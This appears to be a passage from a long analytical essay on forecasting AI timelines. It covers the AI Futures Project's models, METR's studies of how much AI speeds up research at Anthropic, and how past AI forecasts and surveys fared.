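The AI Futures Project keeps Cotra's framework but uses METR's trend, rather than the brain, as the reference point. Its model, published in December 2025, measures progress in effective compute, which is the computing power used to train the leading AI system, multiplied by a factor for improvements in algorithms and data. The project forecasts how fast companies will add chips and staff, and expects growth in both to slow. It then estimates how the time horizon grows with effective compute, and what horizon an AI system would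 need to count as an Automated Coder. Finally, it runs thousands of simulations with different values for the uncertain inputs to produce a range of dates.

Some inputs come from data, and the project describes the others as "intuitive guesses". One guess concerns the shape of the time-horizon curve. Lifland argues that AI will eventually outperform humans at tasks of any length, so its time horizon will be infinite. Steady doubling would never make the horizon infinite, so he thinks each doubling must eventually take less progress than the one before. He gives this about a 90% chance, up from 45% in the project's earlier model.

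To decide how much faster each doubling should be than the last, Lifland asked himself questions such as how hard it is to go from one-minute tasks to five-minute tasks, compared with going from 100-year tasks to 500-year tasks. He then picked the setting that best matched his answers. He also gave some weight to how well the curve fits past measurements, but he was uneasy about this because those measurements barely affect his belief about the curve's eventual shape.

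The horizon an Automated Coder needs is also a guess. Kokotajlo wondered in December whether an 80% horizon of one month would be enough or whether it would have to be 100 years. The table gives a rough calculation of how the two guesses interact. It starts from the May 2026 reading of 3 hours and 6 minutes, assumes that the first doubling takes four months and that a year has 2,000 working hours, and ignores any change in spending or help from AI.

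| 80% horizon required | Months needed if every doubling takes four months | Months needed if each doubling is 10% shorter than the last |
|---|---|---|
| One month | 23 | 18 |
| One year | 37 | 25 |
| Three years | 44 | 27 |
| 100 years | 64 | 33 |

If the doubling time is constant, the choice of requirement can change the answer by more than three years. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, the choice matters much less, because the horizon becomes infinite after 4/(1 − 0.9) = 40 months and every requirement must be met before then. But the answer then depends on the assumed rate of shrinkage. At 5%, the horizon becomes infinite after 80 months, and at 1%, after 400 months, or 33 years.

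In April 2026 Kokotajlo (2026) cut his median requirement from three years to one "due to the impressiveness of Opus 4.6", a new Anthropic model. He and Lifland also shortened their estimates of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 (Kokotajlo) and 4.5 (Lifland), partly because METR's updated set of tasks showed a faster trend and newly measured models continued it. Together with other changes, this moved Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Anyone can check the measurements behind the doubling times, but not the personal impression that led Kokotajlo to lower his requirement.

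The model's second stage runs from the Automated Coder to the Superhuman AI Researcher, at which point a company would rather rely on automated researchers than on the best human team working without AI. Such a system also needs "research taste", or skill at choosing experiments and learning from them, because even a project with unlimited free coding would have to decide which experiments to run on a limited number of chips. In the third stage, AI systems improve themselves without human researchers.

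Two numbers mainly determine whether that improvement accelerates without more chips or better coding. *M* is the number of powers of ten by which the company's research increases, through better taste, when its software becomes ten times as efficient. *β* is the number of powers of ten by which accumulated research must grow to make the software ten times as efficient again. If *M* is larger than *β*, each tenfold gain in efficiency increases research by more than the next one requires, and progress accelerates. The project fits *β* to the history of AI since the early 2010s. For *M*, it mostly relies on surveys about how much better the top researcher at an AI company is than the median one, and on data about how quickly AI has passed through the human range at other skills. With median settings, each doubling of research speed takes 20% longer than the last if taste alone improves. The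 doublings get faster in 38% of simulations.

### The error in the AI 2027 model

The project built this model to replace the one it had released with *AI 2027* in April 2025. In June 2025 titotal published a detailed critique of the earlier model, mainly of its curve, in which each doubling of the horizon took 10% less time than the last. The project had offered little evidence for that figure. On this curve, the horizon becomes infinite within ten times the current doubling time, whether AI can now handle tasks that take an hour or only a second, so the measurements that supposedly supported the forecast hardly affected it. titotal also found that the curve fitted METR's past measurements poorly.

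Lifland has since conceded much of this. On AXRP he said the team had set the parameter to 0.9 because it seemed "roughly reasonable", and had not allowed for any uncertainty about it. Filan asked whether someone with other intuitions could fit the past data equally well and put the point of infinity in 2045 instead of 2027. Lifland answered that the problem was unavoidable until forecasters agreed on which trend to extrapolate and what its levels mean.

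The project found a more basic mistake in how the old model handled AI's help with research. If AI made researchers twice as productive, software in the model improved twice as fast indefinitely. But research gets harder as the easy ideas run out. Even an AI system a million times as productive as today's researchers could barely improve algorithms that were already close to perfect. A bug in the old model also overstated the effect of intermediate systems on research.

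With Lifland's median settings, the old model gave January 2027 for a "superhuman coder", a somewhat stronger milestone than the Automated Coder, and the new model gives December 2031. The project attributes about two years of the difference to a smaller effect of AI on research, one year to slower growth in chips and staff, one to limited computing power for experiments, and one to new parameter estimates. It says these modelling improvements changed its views more than the evidence that emerged after April. Readers of *AI 2027* were therefore relying on a date that better modelling could have moved by several years at the time.

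### Replacing the time horizon

By August 2026 the project had lost some confidence in METR's trend as the basis of its model. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, wrote that it was unclear whether any finite horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder. They added two alternatives, company revenue and coding uplift (the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at leading companies). They preferred uplift and offered a simple version that readers can work out by hand.

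The simple version assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo put current uplift at 2, meaning that programmers work twice as fast with AI. He put the doubling time at five months and the uplift of an Automated Coder at 20. Uplift minus one would then have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂ 19 = 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the Automated Coder would arrive in May 2028.

Kokotajlo's uplift of 2 is a compromise between several sources. A METR study found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, though METR thought this too low because programmers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Anthropic employees' estimates in an internal survey averaged 4. Ryan Greenblatt privately estimated 1.7 for AI research work as a whole. The same formula would have given spring 2029 with an uplift of 1.2 and September 2027 with an uplift of 4. The Anthropic survey also implied a doubling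 time of about 3.5 months, but Kokotajlo chose five months, partly in deference to Lifland and Greenblatt, who have a "subjective sense" that it is longer.

After weighing all three methods and making their own adjustments, the forecasters gave these dates for the Automated Coder, on the assumption that development goes as fast as is technically feasible:

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
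|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

Because of this assumption, the forecasts do not cover what will happen if governments or companies decide to slow down. Lifland and colleagues found it "somewhat encouraging" that the estimates based on time horizon, uplift and revenue gave similar dates, but the same people chose the inputs for all three. They acknowledge that they may have subconsciously picked values that confirmed their existing views. They tried not to look at the results before choosing inputs, but Lifland had seen those of the simple uplift model before he set his own uplift inputs.

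### What a model adds to the guesses in it

A model can show consequences of its inputs that the person supplying them has missed, even though it adds no new information about AI. Kokotajlo wrote in December 2025 that his intuition still put the Automated Coder less than five years away, sooner than the model did. He concluded that his intuition was probably wrong and mostly went with the model, although he had chosen its parameters himself. People may be able to judge how fast horizons are growing and how much chips limit research, but be bad at combining those judgements in their heads.

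The benefit depends on people having stable views about the parts. A commenter under the forum copy of *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) first put his medians between Kokotajlo's and Lifland's. After looking at his numbers more closely, he decided he was close to Lifland on both milestones and remarked that his views weren't very stable on reflection. If the inputs shift this easily, running thousands of simulations on them produces a smooth but misleadingly precise curve.

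The extra parts of an elaborate model also need justification. For the Automated Coder, the full model gives much the same answer as the three-number uplift calculation or a line extended from METR's latest reading to a horizon of one year. The extra parts are more useful for questions that no single trend covers, such as how quickly the Superhuman AI Researcher would follow. Kokotajlo trusts the model less on those questions because so little is known about the process it describes.

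Publishing a model lets other people find its faults. titotal could dispute the 10% because it was a number in a file, and Lifland could identify which mistake had made the earlier dates too soon. If the forecast had been an unexplained "2027", critics could only have said that it sounded early. Still, both Lifland and Halstead adjust the output. Lifland moves the date later to allow for undiscovered mistakes, and Halstead lowers the chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 from the model's 70% to 60% because 70% feels too confident.

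An explicit model also makes near-term predictions, which count against it if they fail. In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues inferred from a METR report that AI was already speeding up progress 1.7-fold (*Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026). Three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of the model had given this outcome less than a 4% chance.

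## Evidence from inside AI companies

The 1.7-fold speed-up that Lifland, Halstead and colleagues inferred matters because the shortest timelines now depend on AI speeding up its own development. Suppose a company would take four years to reach a milestone at its pace before AI helped with research. If AI has doubled that pace and the pace then stays constant, the company will take two years. If the pace then keeps doubling every year, it will take about 15 months. With a speed-up of 1.3 and no further acceleration, it will take slightly more than three years.

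Outsiders can test a released model, but they can't watch researchers work or count their experiments. They also see new models late. Three Anthropic models that finished training between July and October 2026 were still unreleased in early November, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Estimates of how much AI speeds up AI development therefore come from the companies and their staff, or from the few outsiders a company lets in.

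### How well programmers judge their own speed

The best-known test of such self-reports is *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, a randomised trial that METR published in July 2025. Sixteen programmers listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs and adding features, in large open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. For each task, METR randomly decided whether the programmer could use AI. When they could, most used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and the Claude models of early 2025.

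Before starting, the programmers expected AI to cut the time they needed by 24%. Afterwards they thought it had cut the time by 20%. In fact they took 19% longer on the tasks where they could use AI (the 95% confidence interval ran from 2% to 39% longer). They believed AI had made them 1.25 times as fast when it had made them about 0.84 times as fast, an overestimate by a factor of about 1.5. Outside experts did no better, with economists predicting a 39% saving in time and machine-learning researchers 38%.

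The slowdown is weak evidence about 2026, because the tools were early and the programmers knew their code so well that they had less to gain from help than most people would. Their mistake about their own speed is harder to dismiss, because they made it just after finishing tasks they understood thoroughly.

METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) includes data from a second study, which began in August 2025 and used newer tools. Programmers who returned from the first trial now took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and newly recruited ones took 4% less. Both confidence intervals include no effect. METR lost volunteers who didn't want to work without AI, and participants held back some tasks they would have hated to do by hand, so the study probably missed the tasks on which AI helped most. This problem gets worse as the tools improve, because a trial needs people who will work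 without them. The experiment that could correct self-reports therefore becomes harder to run as more depends on those reports.

### What companies report about themselves

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, a measure that doesn't rely on anyone's impressions. Anthropic calls this "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain" because it ignores the quality of the code. In a July note for METR, Thomas Kwa argued that under standard economic assumptions the figure still implies that coding agents alone make individual researchers more than twice as productive. The same statistic can thus support estimates of the productivity gain from a little over twofold to nearly eightfold, depending on how valuable the extra code is.

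Anthropic has also surveyed its staff about their use of its models, and cited the results in the automated research section of its February 2026 risk report. In a review that May, METR (2026) judged that the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk because the sample was too small, the answer options were too coarse, and the framing was poor. METR also cited its own earlier research on how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such questions. It noted that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no", and recommended a bigger sample and finer answer options.

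METR's more basic objection was that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI might speed up research substantially before it could automate research fully. A survey that asks whether a model can replace a researcher will miss this, because people who answer "no" may still be working twice as fast as before. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the risk report also relied heavily on other evidence the public could not see, including internal tests of AI research ability and internal monitoring for signs of acceleration.

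By October, Anthropic's staff were reporting much larger gains. In informal Slack polls, people using the company's most capable internal model estimated on average that they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI, roughly double the estimate for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Infobae's news report *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) says METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because people had put little effort into their answers and because individual productivity gains are not the same as gains for the whole company.

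The second reason probably matters more. If Anthropic's staff overestimated their speed by the same factor of 1.5 as the programmers in METR's trial, their 12-fold gain would shrink only to 8-fold. But suppose a researcher used to spend half of each project writing code and half waiting for experiments to run. If she now writes the code 12 times as fast, she could truthfully report a 12-fold gain on her own work, but each project would still take 0.5 + 0.5/12 = 54% as long as before, so she would finish projects only about 1.8 times as fast.

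### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, is the most detailed outside study of the question so far. METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. The work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing data.

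METR had broad access. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a blog post by thezvi that quotes METR's report at length, lists what METR saw: benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute and the efficiency of algorithms, staff numbers, records of code and AI use, internal surveys, and about 15 interviews. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better AI systems.) In a few cases Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive.

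METR's main published measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmark results into one score. METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models grew 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before.

Press accounts give different ranges for this result because METR gave several, each answering a different question.

| Range | What it covers |
|---|---|
| 1.5 to 2.8 | Statistical uncertainty in the 1.9 (a 95% confidence interval) |
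| 1.1 to 2.9 | How far the benchmark estimate moves under other reasonable ways of analysing the data |
| 1.3 to 3 | METR's overall judgement of how fast Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks |

The last range has a central estimate of "around twice" the rate from March 2024 to October 2025. thezvi labels it "CI", for confidence interval, but it has no stated probability. METR wrote only that it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer either end. The second range deserves more attention than it has had, because its lower end would mean hardly any acceleration.

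The estimate also depends on which developers' models are included. When METR included models from all developers, the acceleration fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny explains that METR offered two possible reasons for the difference. Anthropic's older scores may have been too low, which would make its later progress look faster than it was, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

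The unreleased models also affect the estimate. Anthropic's documentation for Haiku 5.5, a released model, had given an acceleration of 1.7, and Infobae reports that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models. On public models alone, thezvi concedes, one could argue that there was a single jump when Mythos appeared and no lasting change of pace. The two are hard to distinguish over only a year. If a company makes 12 months of ordinary progress in a year and also gets a one-off jump worth 11 months, it makes 23 months of progress, or 1.9 times the usual amount, but returns to 12 the next year. The main evidence against a one-off jump is Models 2, 3 and 4, which nobody outside the company can yet test.

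### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR says it is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for most of the acceleration today, perhaps 80%, although other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. If AI accounts for 80% of the increase in the pace of progress from 1 to 1.9, it has multiplied that pace by about 1.7, the same speed-up that Lifland and colleagues inferred.

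The 80% figure is much less certain than the 1.9. METR could calculate the growth in scores, but to attribute part of that growth to AI, it had to judge what Anthropic would have achieved without AI, and there is no AI-free version of the company for comparison. Anthropic's researchers told METR that they mostly use AI as an assistant and that it makes few fully autonomous contributions, though METR saw signs that such contributions would soon matter more.

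A new training method can also speed up AI progress for a while, even if humans do all the research. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) fitted several curves to past results on four measures of capability and compared how well each curve predicted results it had not been fitted to. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, which Epoch AI attributed to reasoning models, systems trained to work through a problem at length before answering.

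Before METR's report came out, Todd also doubted, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, that AI was making Anthropic's researchers productive enough to explain the company's recent progress. One explanation he preferred was that Anthropic had built a much larger model, perhaps five times the size, and so brought forward progress that would have come later. METR's finding about training compute counts against this explanation. But the public can't check how METR reached the finding, or how it weighed new training methods against help from AI.

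METR lists ways it could be wrong in either direction. The index measures tasks that are easy to verify, and progress may be slower on work that is hard to specify or grade. Anthropic's growth between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually low, which would inflate any comparison with it. But automating more research tasks could speed up progress further. METR saw no evidence of a serious bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data over the next 12 months. However, its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the work, and it isn't confident in the latest one.

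### What Anthropic removed

Under the terms of the assessment, Anthropic could remove any non-public information from what METR published, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether METR's findings depended significantly on the missing material. METR wrote a full report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR's findings did depend significantly on the removed material. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions, along with a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

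Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that explaining exactly what drives the speed-up would reveal commercial secrets and help other companies go faster, which would worsen the risks that worry METR. The argument is reasonable, but it would apply to almost any convincing evidence on the subject, because details that show how AI speeds up research would probably also be useful to competitors.

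A reader has to trust that Anthropic gave METR a fair selection of its data and that METR interpreted it well. METR's interpretation is hard to take on trust, because METR says that much of the hidden evidence has several plausible interpretations and that researchers on both sides are unsure how to fit it together. METR's team also disagreed. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that "around twice" was the view of most of those who worked on the project. The public cannot tell whether the dissenters had a better explanation for the same data.

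The public and private versions of Anthropic's risk report show how much difference access can make. The public version, published in August, described a significant speed-up from AI, but less than twofold. The private version was less definite, Brinsa reports. Its central estimate was just under two, and Anthropic thought that figure more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true factor exceeded two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private report's leading indicators. It concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

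The small gap between 1.97 and 2 matters because Anthropic made a factor of two a threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy, the safety rules it sets for itself. The policy applies when progress is twice as fast as the fastest rate the company sustained before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with the company that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold. Anthropic wrote in November, in its filing for a public share sale, that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration.

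METR's estimate of "around twice" compares progress with the rate from March 2024 to October 2025, while the policy compares it with the fastest sustained rate. If that period was unusually slow, which METR says is possible, the acceleration under the policy's measure is smaller than METR's estimate. The estimate therefore does not settle whether the policy's threshold has been met.

### From a speed-up to a date

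Ajeya Cotra, who wrote the biological anchors report and now works at METR, thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. She took no part in the assessment and saw only the public version. She argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by far more than that.

The first of the three steps in Cotra's argument is that capability grows through both more training compute and better software. Suppose each used to supply half of the progress. If compute is still growing at the same rate, software must supply three times as much as before to double the overall pace of progress, since 0.5 + 1.5 = 2. Cotra uses a range of two to three for this multiple.

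She then considers the two inputs to better software, researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If they matter about equally, the pace of software progress is proportional to the square root of each. With no extra computing power, doubling the pace takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the gain in labour must keep growing to hold the new pace. Cotra's final estimate is a gain of about tenfold, which she describes as very uncertain.

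She remarks that this fits the staff's 12-fold estimate surprisingly well. Repeating the calculation across METR's uncertainty range makes the match less impressive. If the pace of progress has risen only 1.3-fold, software must supply 1.6 times as much as before, which takes 2.6 times the labour, while a threefold rise requires five times as much from software and 25 times the labour. Even without the last step, this range is wide enough to fit almost any answer the staff might have given in a poll.

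Cotra's larger claim is that the process could compound, with better AI speeding up researchers even more. Her naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) within a year. It assumes that no bottleneck appears, the part of its assessment that METR is least confident about.

The AI Futures Project also treated the report as a reason to forecast much earlier dates. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland moved his median for the Superhuman AI Researcher from about 2030 to 2027. That is a very large change in three months, and it follows from his model, in which AI that speeds up research brings all later milestones closer.

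How much METR's report should change a forecaster's mind depends on how likely they thought such a large speed-up was beforehand and how much they trust the report. Suppose they had given a 4% chance to a speed-up as large as the one the report implies, which is about what Kokotajlo's version of the model gave. If they think such a report is five times as likely when the speed-up is real as when it isn't, their 4% should rise to 17%. If they think it is 20 times as likely, it should rise to 45%. To end up confident that the speed-up is real, they must either place a lot of trust in METR's reading of evidence they haven't seen or have already doubted the model's 4%. The second is quite possible, since Lifland and Halstead never took the model's output at face value.

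Other forecasters had also underestimated the speed-up. According to thezvi, Ryan Greenblatt had expected only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, and METR's team had not expected a substantial speed-up. thezvi changed his own views only slightly because he had already believed the companies' claims. He also quotes Benjamin Todd, who had been skeptical before the report. Todd extrapolated Anthropic's internal data and projected that AI would be leading the company's research by mid-2027 and perhaps be close to automating all of it by the end of that year.

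### OpenAI's smaller increase

OpenAI published a report on 18 November that found only a small increase on a similar measure. If AI were speeding up research at every leading company, the speedup should appear at OpenAI too, since its staff also use advanced models that the public doesn't have. OpenAI's result weakens the case that METR's findings apply to the whole industry. It fits better with the 1.4 that METR got from all developers' models than with the 1.9 for Anthropic alone.

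The difference could be real, either because Anthropic uses AI more effectively in research or because it started from a lower level and caught up. It could also come from the measurements, since each company chose its own, and a benchmark index can exaggerate or hide a change of pace depending on which tests it includes. A forecaster who moved a date by three years because of Anthropic's result should move it partway back because of OpenAI's, unless there is reason to trust the first result more, such as METR's independence. But only one company needs to succeed to produce a Superhuman AI Researcher, so a slow rival would change the forecast only by casting doubt on the measurement at Anthropic.

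McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks, including where it stands against the threshold. That analysis will also come from the company, which has the same reasons to leave things out. Outsiders will be able to check better when Anthropic releases Models 2, 3 and 4 or their successors, because they can then run the models on tests that Anthropic did not choose and see whether the steeper line still appears.

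## How earlier forecasts turned out

The predicted dates in many AI forecasts have already passed, and the earliest forecasts did badly. In 1957 Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research, said that a computer would be the world's chess champion within ten years, but it took forty. In 1962 the mathematician I. J. Good guessed that intelligent machines would set off an explosion in science in about 1978. By 1970 he expected an "ultraintelligent machine" in about 1994.

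Muehlhauser (2016) traced many such predictions to their original sources for Open Philanthropy. He found that optimism peaked between 1956 and 1973, but that later writers often exaggerate it. Simon's best-known line, that within twenty years machines would be capable of "any work that a man can do", comes from a passage about the kinds of work in which people would keep an advantage. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, another founder of AI, as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years, but Minsky denied having said it.

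Ordinary researchers were more cautious. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, 27% expected human-level AI within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years and 42% later than that. The first two groups, more than half of the respondents, have turned out wrong. But AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* puts the survey's median at 50 years, longer than in eight of the ten surveys it lists from 2005 onwards.

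### Armstrong and Sotala's 95 predictions

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, analysed 95 published predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. The most common answer was 16 to 25 years away, given in 21 of 62 predictions by experts and 13 of 33 by non-experts. They concluded that experts' predictions looked just like those of non-experts, and like the 15 predictions that had already failed. Psychologists have found that experts judge best on repeated tasks with quick feedback, but people who forecast human-level AI get no feedback.

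Armstrong and Sotala's comparison of experts with non-experts came from a spreadsheet error. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, showed that the column they had read as marking experts recorded how each prediction was justified. Ray Kurzweil and Hans Moravec, among others, appeared in both the expert and non-expert groups. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction, and Armstrong sorted the predictions again. He found that 54% of AGI researchers' predictions placed AI 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27% for other AI researchers, 47% for futurists and 13% for everyone else. The data are sparse, but the groups seem to differ.

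AI Impacts points out a different flaw in the comparison with failed predictions. Suppose that in each of 1990, 2000 and 2010, one person predicts AI in 10 years, one in 20 and one in 30. By 2015 three of the nine predictions have failed: the 10-year and 20-year ones from 1990 and the 10-year one from 2000. Their average length is about 13 years, while the average for all nine is 20. Failed predictions should be shorter on average than the rest even if people's habits never change, so a close match between the two isn't evidence that recent predictions share the faults of old ones. Neither correction removes the tendency to answer "in a couple of decades" or the lack of feedback.

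### The XPT's questions on AI

Forecasters have had much more feedback since then, because organisers now ask about events only a few years away. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* covers the 38 of 172 XPT questions with known outcomes. Four of them tested AI on mathematics, general knowledge or reading. The table gives the probability each group assigned to what happened. It also gives Brier scores, calculated by treating each outcome as a yes-or-no event. A constant forecast of 50% would score 0.25.

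| Outcome | Experts' probability | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' Brier score | Superforecasters' Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% | 0.62 | 0.82 |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% | 0.56 | 0.86 |
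| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% | 0.32 | 0.64 |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% | 0.58 | 0.82 |

Both groups did worse than a coin toss on all four questions, and superforecasters did worse than experts. Experts gave the Olympiad result 3.7 times as much probability as superforecasters did. Multiplying the ratios for all four questions gives odds of about 65 to 1 in the experts' favour, which would be strong evidence that they understood AI better if the questions were independent. But the same few years of progress in language models lay behind all four results, so anyone who underestimated that progress would have missed all of them. The evidence is therefore probably closer in strength to that from a single question.

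The Forecasting Research Institute's results on climate technology help explain why superforecasters and experts were still about equally accurate over all 38 questions. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the median expert expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Superforecasters expected facilities to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year and experts expected 0.60 million, but the facilities captured only 0.01 million. Superforecasters expected less technological change than experts in both fields, which hurt their accuracy on AI and helped it on climate. A general habit of doubting new technology would produce the same pattern, without special insight into either field.

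Forecasters were underestimating progress on AI benchmarks before the XPT. The AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt ran forecasting contests from 2021 to 2023. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), forecasters in the first contest expected the best MMLU score to rise from 44% to 57.1% by June 2022, but it reached 67.5%. For 2023 Steinhardt added his own forecasts and did well, with the MATH result at the 41st percentile of his distribution and the MMLU result at the 66th. Sarma and colleagues report that the Metaculus crowd was also well calibrated, while forecasters on Hypermind, another platform, underestimated the results most. Forecasters can therefore avoid underestimating benchmark progress, at least if they know the field and have just seen others make that mistake.

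### Milestones from the researcher surveys

AI Impacts' surveys also include tasks that AI has since mastered. Scott Alexander, who writes *Astral Codex Ten*, had judges grade these in 2023. He reports in *Through a Glass Darkly* that the 2016 respondents were too early on six milestones and too late on six. They gave AI an even chance of writing a good high-school history essay by 2023, the year he says it did so.

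The 2022 respondents did far worse, although they had six more years of evidence. Nine milestones arrived before their median forecast dates, and none arrived later. Respondents had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of arriving that early. ChatGPT met five of the milestones three months after the survey closed, but respondents had expected these to take four to ten years. They also gave future dates for things AI had already done, such as playing poker well enough to win the World Series.

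Alexander suspects that many respondents choose a number of years that sounds right for an easy, medium or hard problem, whatever year they answer in. If so, the 2016 respondents were lucky that "about seven years" was correct for essays, and the 2022 respondents gave much the same numbers when the achievements were months away. The median milestone date moved three years later in the six years between the surveys, about halfway between what fixed dates and fixed numbers of years would produce. Grading the forecasts involves some judgement. Alexander counts human-level transcription of accented speech as achieved when he scores the 2016 survey, but not when he scores the 2022 one.

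Forecasts may turn out to have been furthest off about mathematics. In December 2024, the median AI Impacts respondent expected AI to solve a major open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, writes that AI "seems to have" solved a Millennium problem in September 2026. The claim comes from OpenAI and concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Nobody has formally validated the proof, and Todd expects that validation could take several years. OpenAI also claims to have solved hundreds of other long-standing problems.

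A median of 2054 leaves half the probability for earlier years, so a solution in 2026 would not by itself show that respondents were unreasonable. But it would have come 28 years before their median and only 21 months after they answered. Other groups also expected a longer wait. In LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), 277 experts surveyed in August and September 2025 gave AI about a 60% chance of at least substantially helping to solve a Millennium problem by 2040. Todd gave a 7% chance by December 2027, a forecast that will score 0.86 if the proof holds up.

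### LEAP's forecasts so far

Several of LEAP's questions are about the end of 2025 or 2026, and AI has already exceeded some of the forecasts. The table combines figures from Todd and the Forecasting Research Institute.

| Question | Forecast | What has happened |
|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench Pro (hard programming problems), 2026 | 14% (median expert) | 33% soon after the survey closed in December 2025 |
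| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics), end of 2026 | 32% (Todd, who was more optimistic than most) | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Longest 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | 3.4 hours (median expert) | 3 hours 6 minutes by May 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 | 4% (most panelists) | 5.7% |

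OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved five of the 15 programming problems, or 33%, which the median expert had not expected until the end of 2030. The result is less dramatic than it looks, because each problem is worth almost seven percentage points and the forecast of 14% amounted to about two solved problems. A reader who commented on the Forecasting Research Institute's post pointed out that earlier models had together solved three, so the best single score exaggerated the gain. The problems also change every quarter, and the institute says the question will resolve to at least 33% even if models do worse on later sets, so an unusually easy set can only raise the final result. Todd gives a higher score of 53% by the end of 2025.

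FrontierMath changed too. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, a June 2026 update addressed errors in 42% of the problems. If an error made the official answer wrong, a correct solution would have been marked wrong, so some of the rise to 94% may come from corrections to the problems rather than better AI. But the 40% score, which beat Todd's forecast a year early, predates the update.

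The panel's forecasts of time horizons were wrong partly because they started from too low a figure for current AI. The Forecasting Research Institute had given panelists a starting value of 1.5 hours, but Todd says that AI had already reached three hours in April. Many panelists' year-end forecasts therefore roughly matched what an existing system could already do.

The figures for AI use at work are weaker evidence that panelists expected change to come too slowly. Panelists started from the outdated figure of 2%, so a forecast of 4% implied that use would double. If use actually rose from about 4% to 5.7%, it grew by only about 40%. In that case, panelists underestimated how much people used AI but overestimated how fast use was growing.

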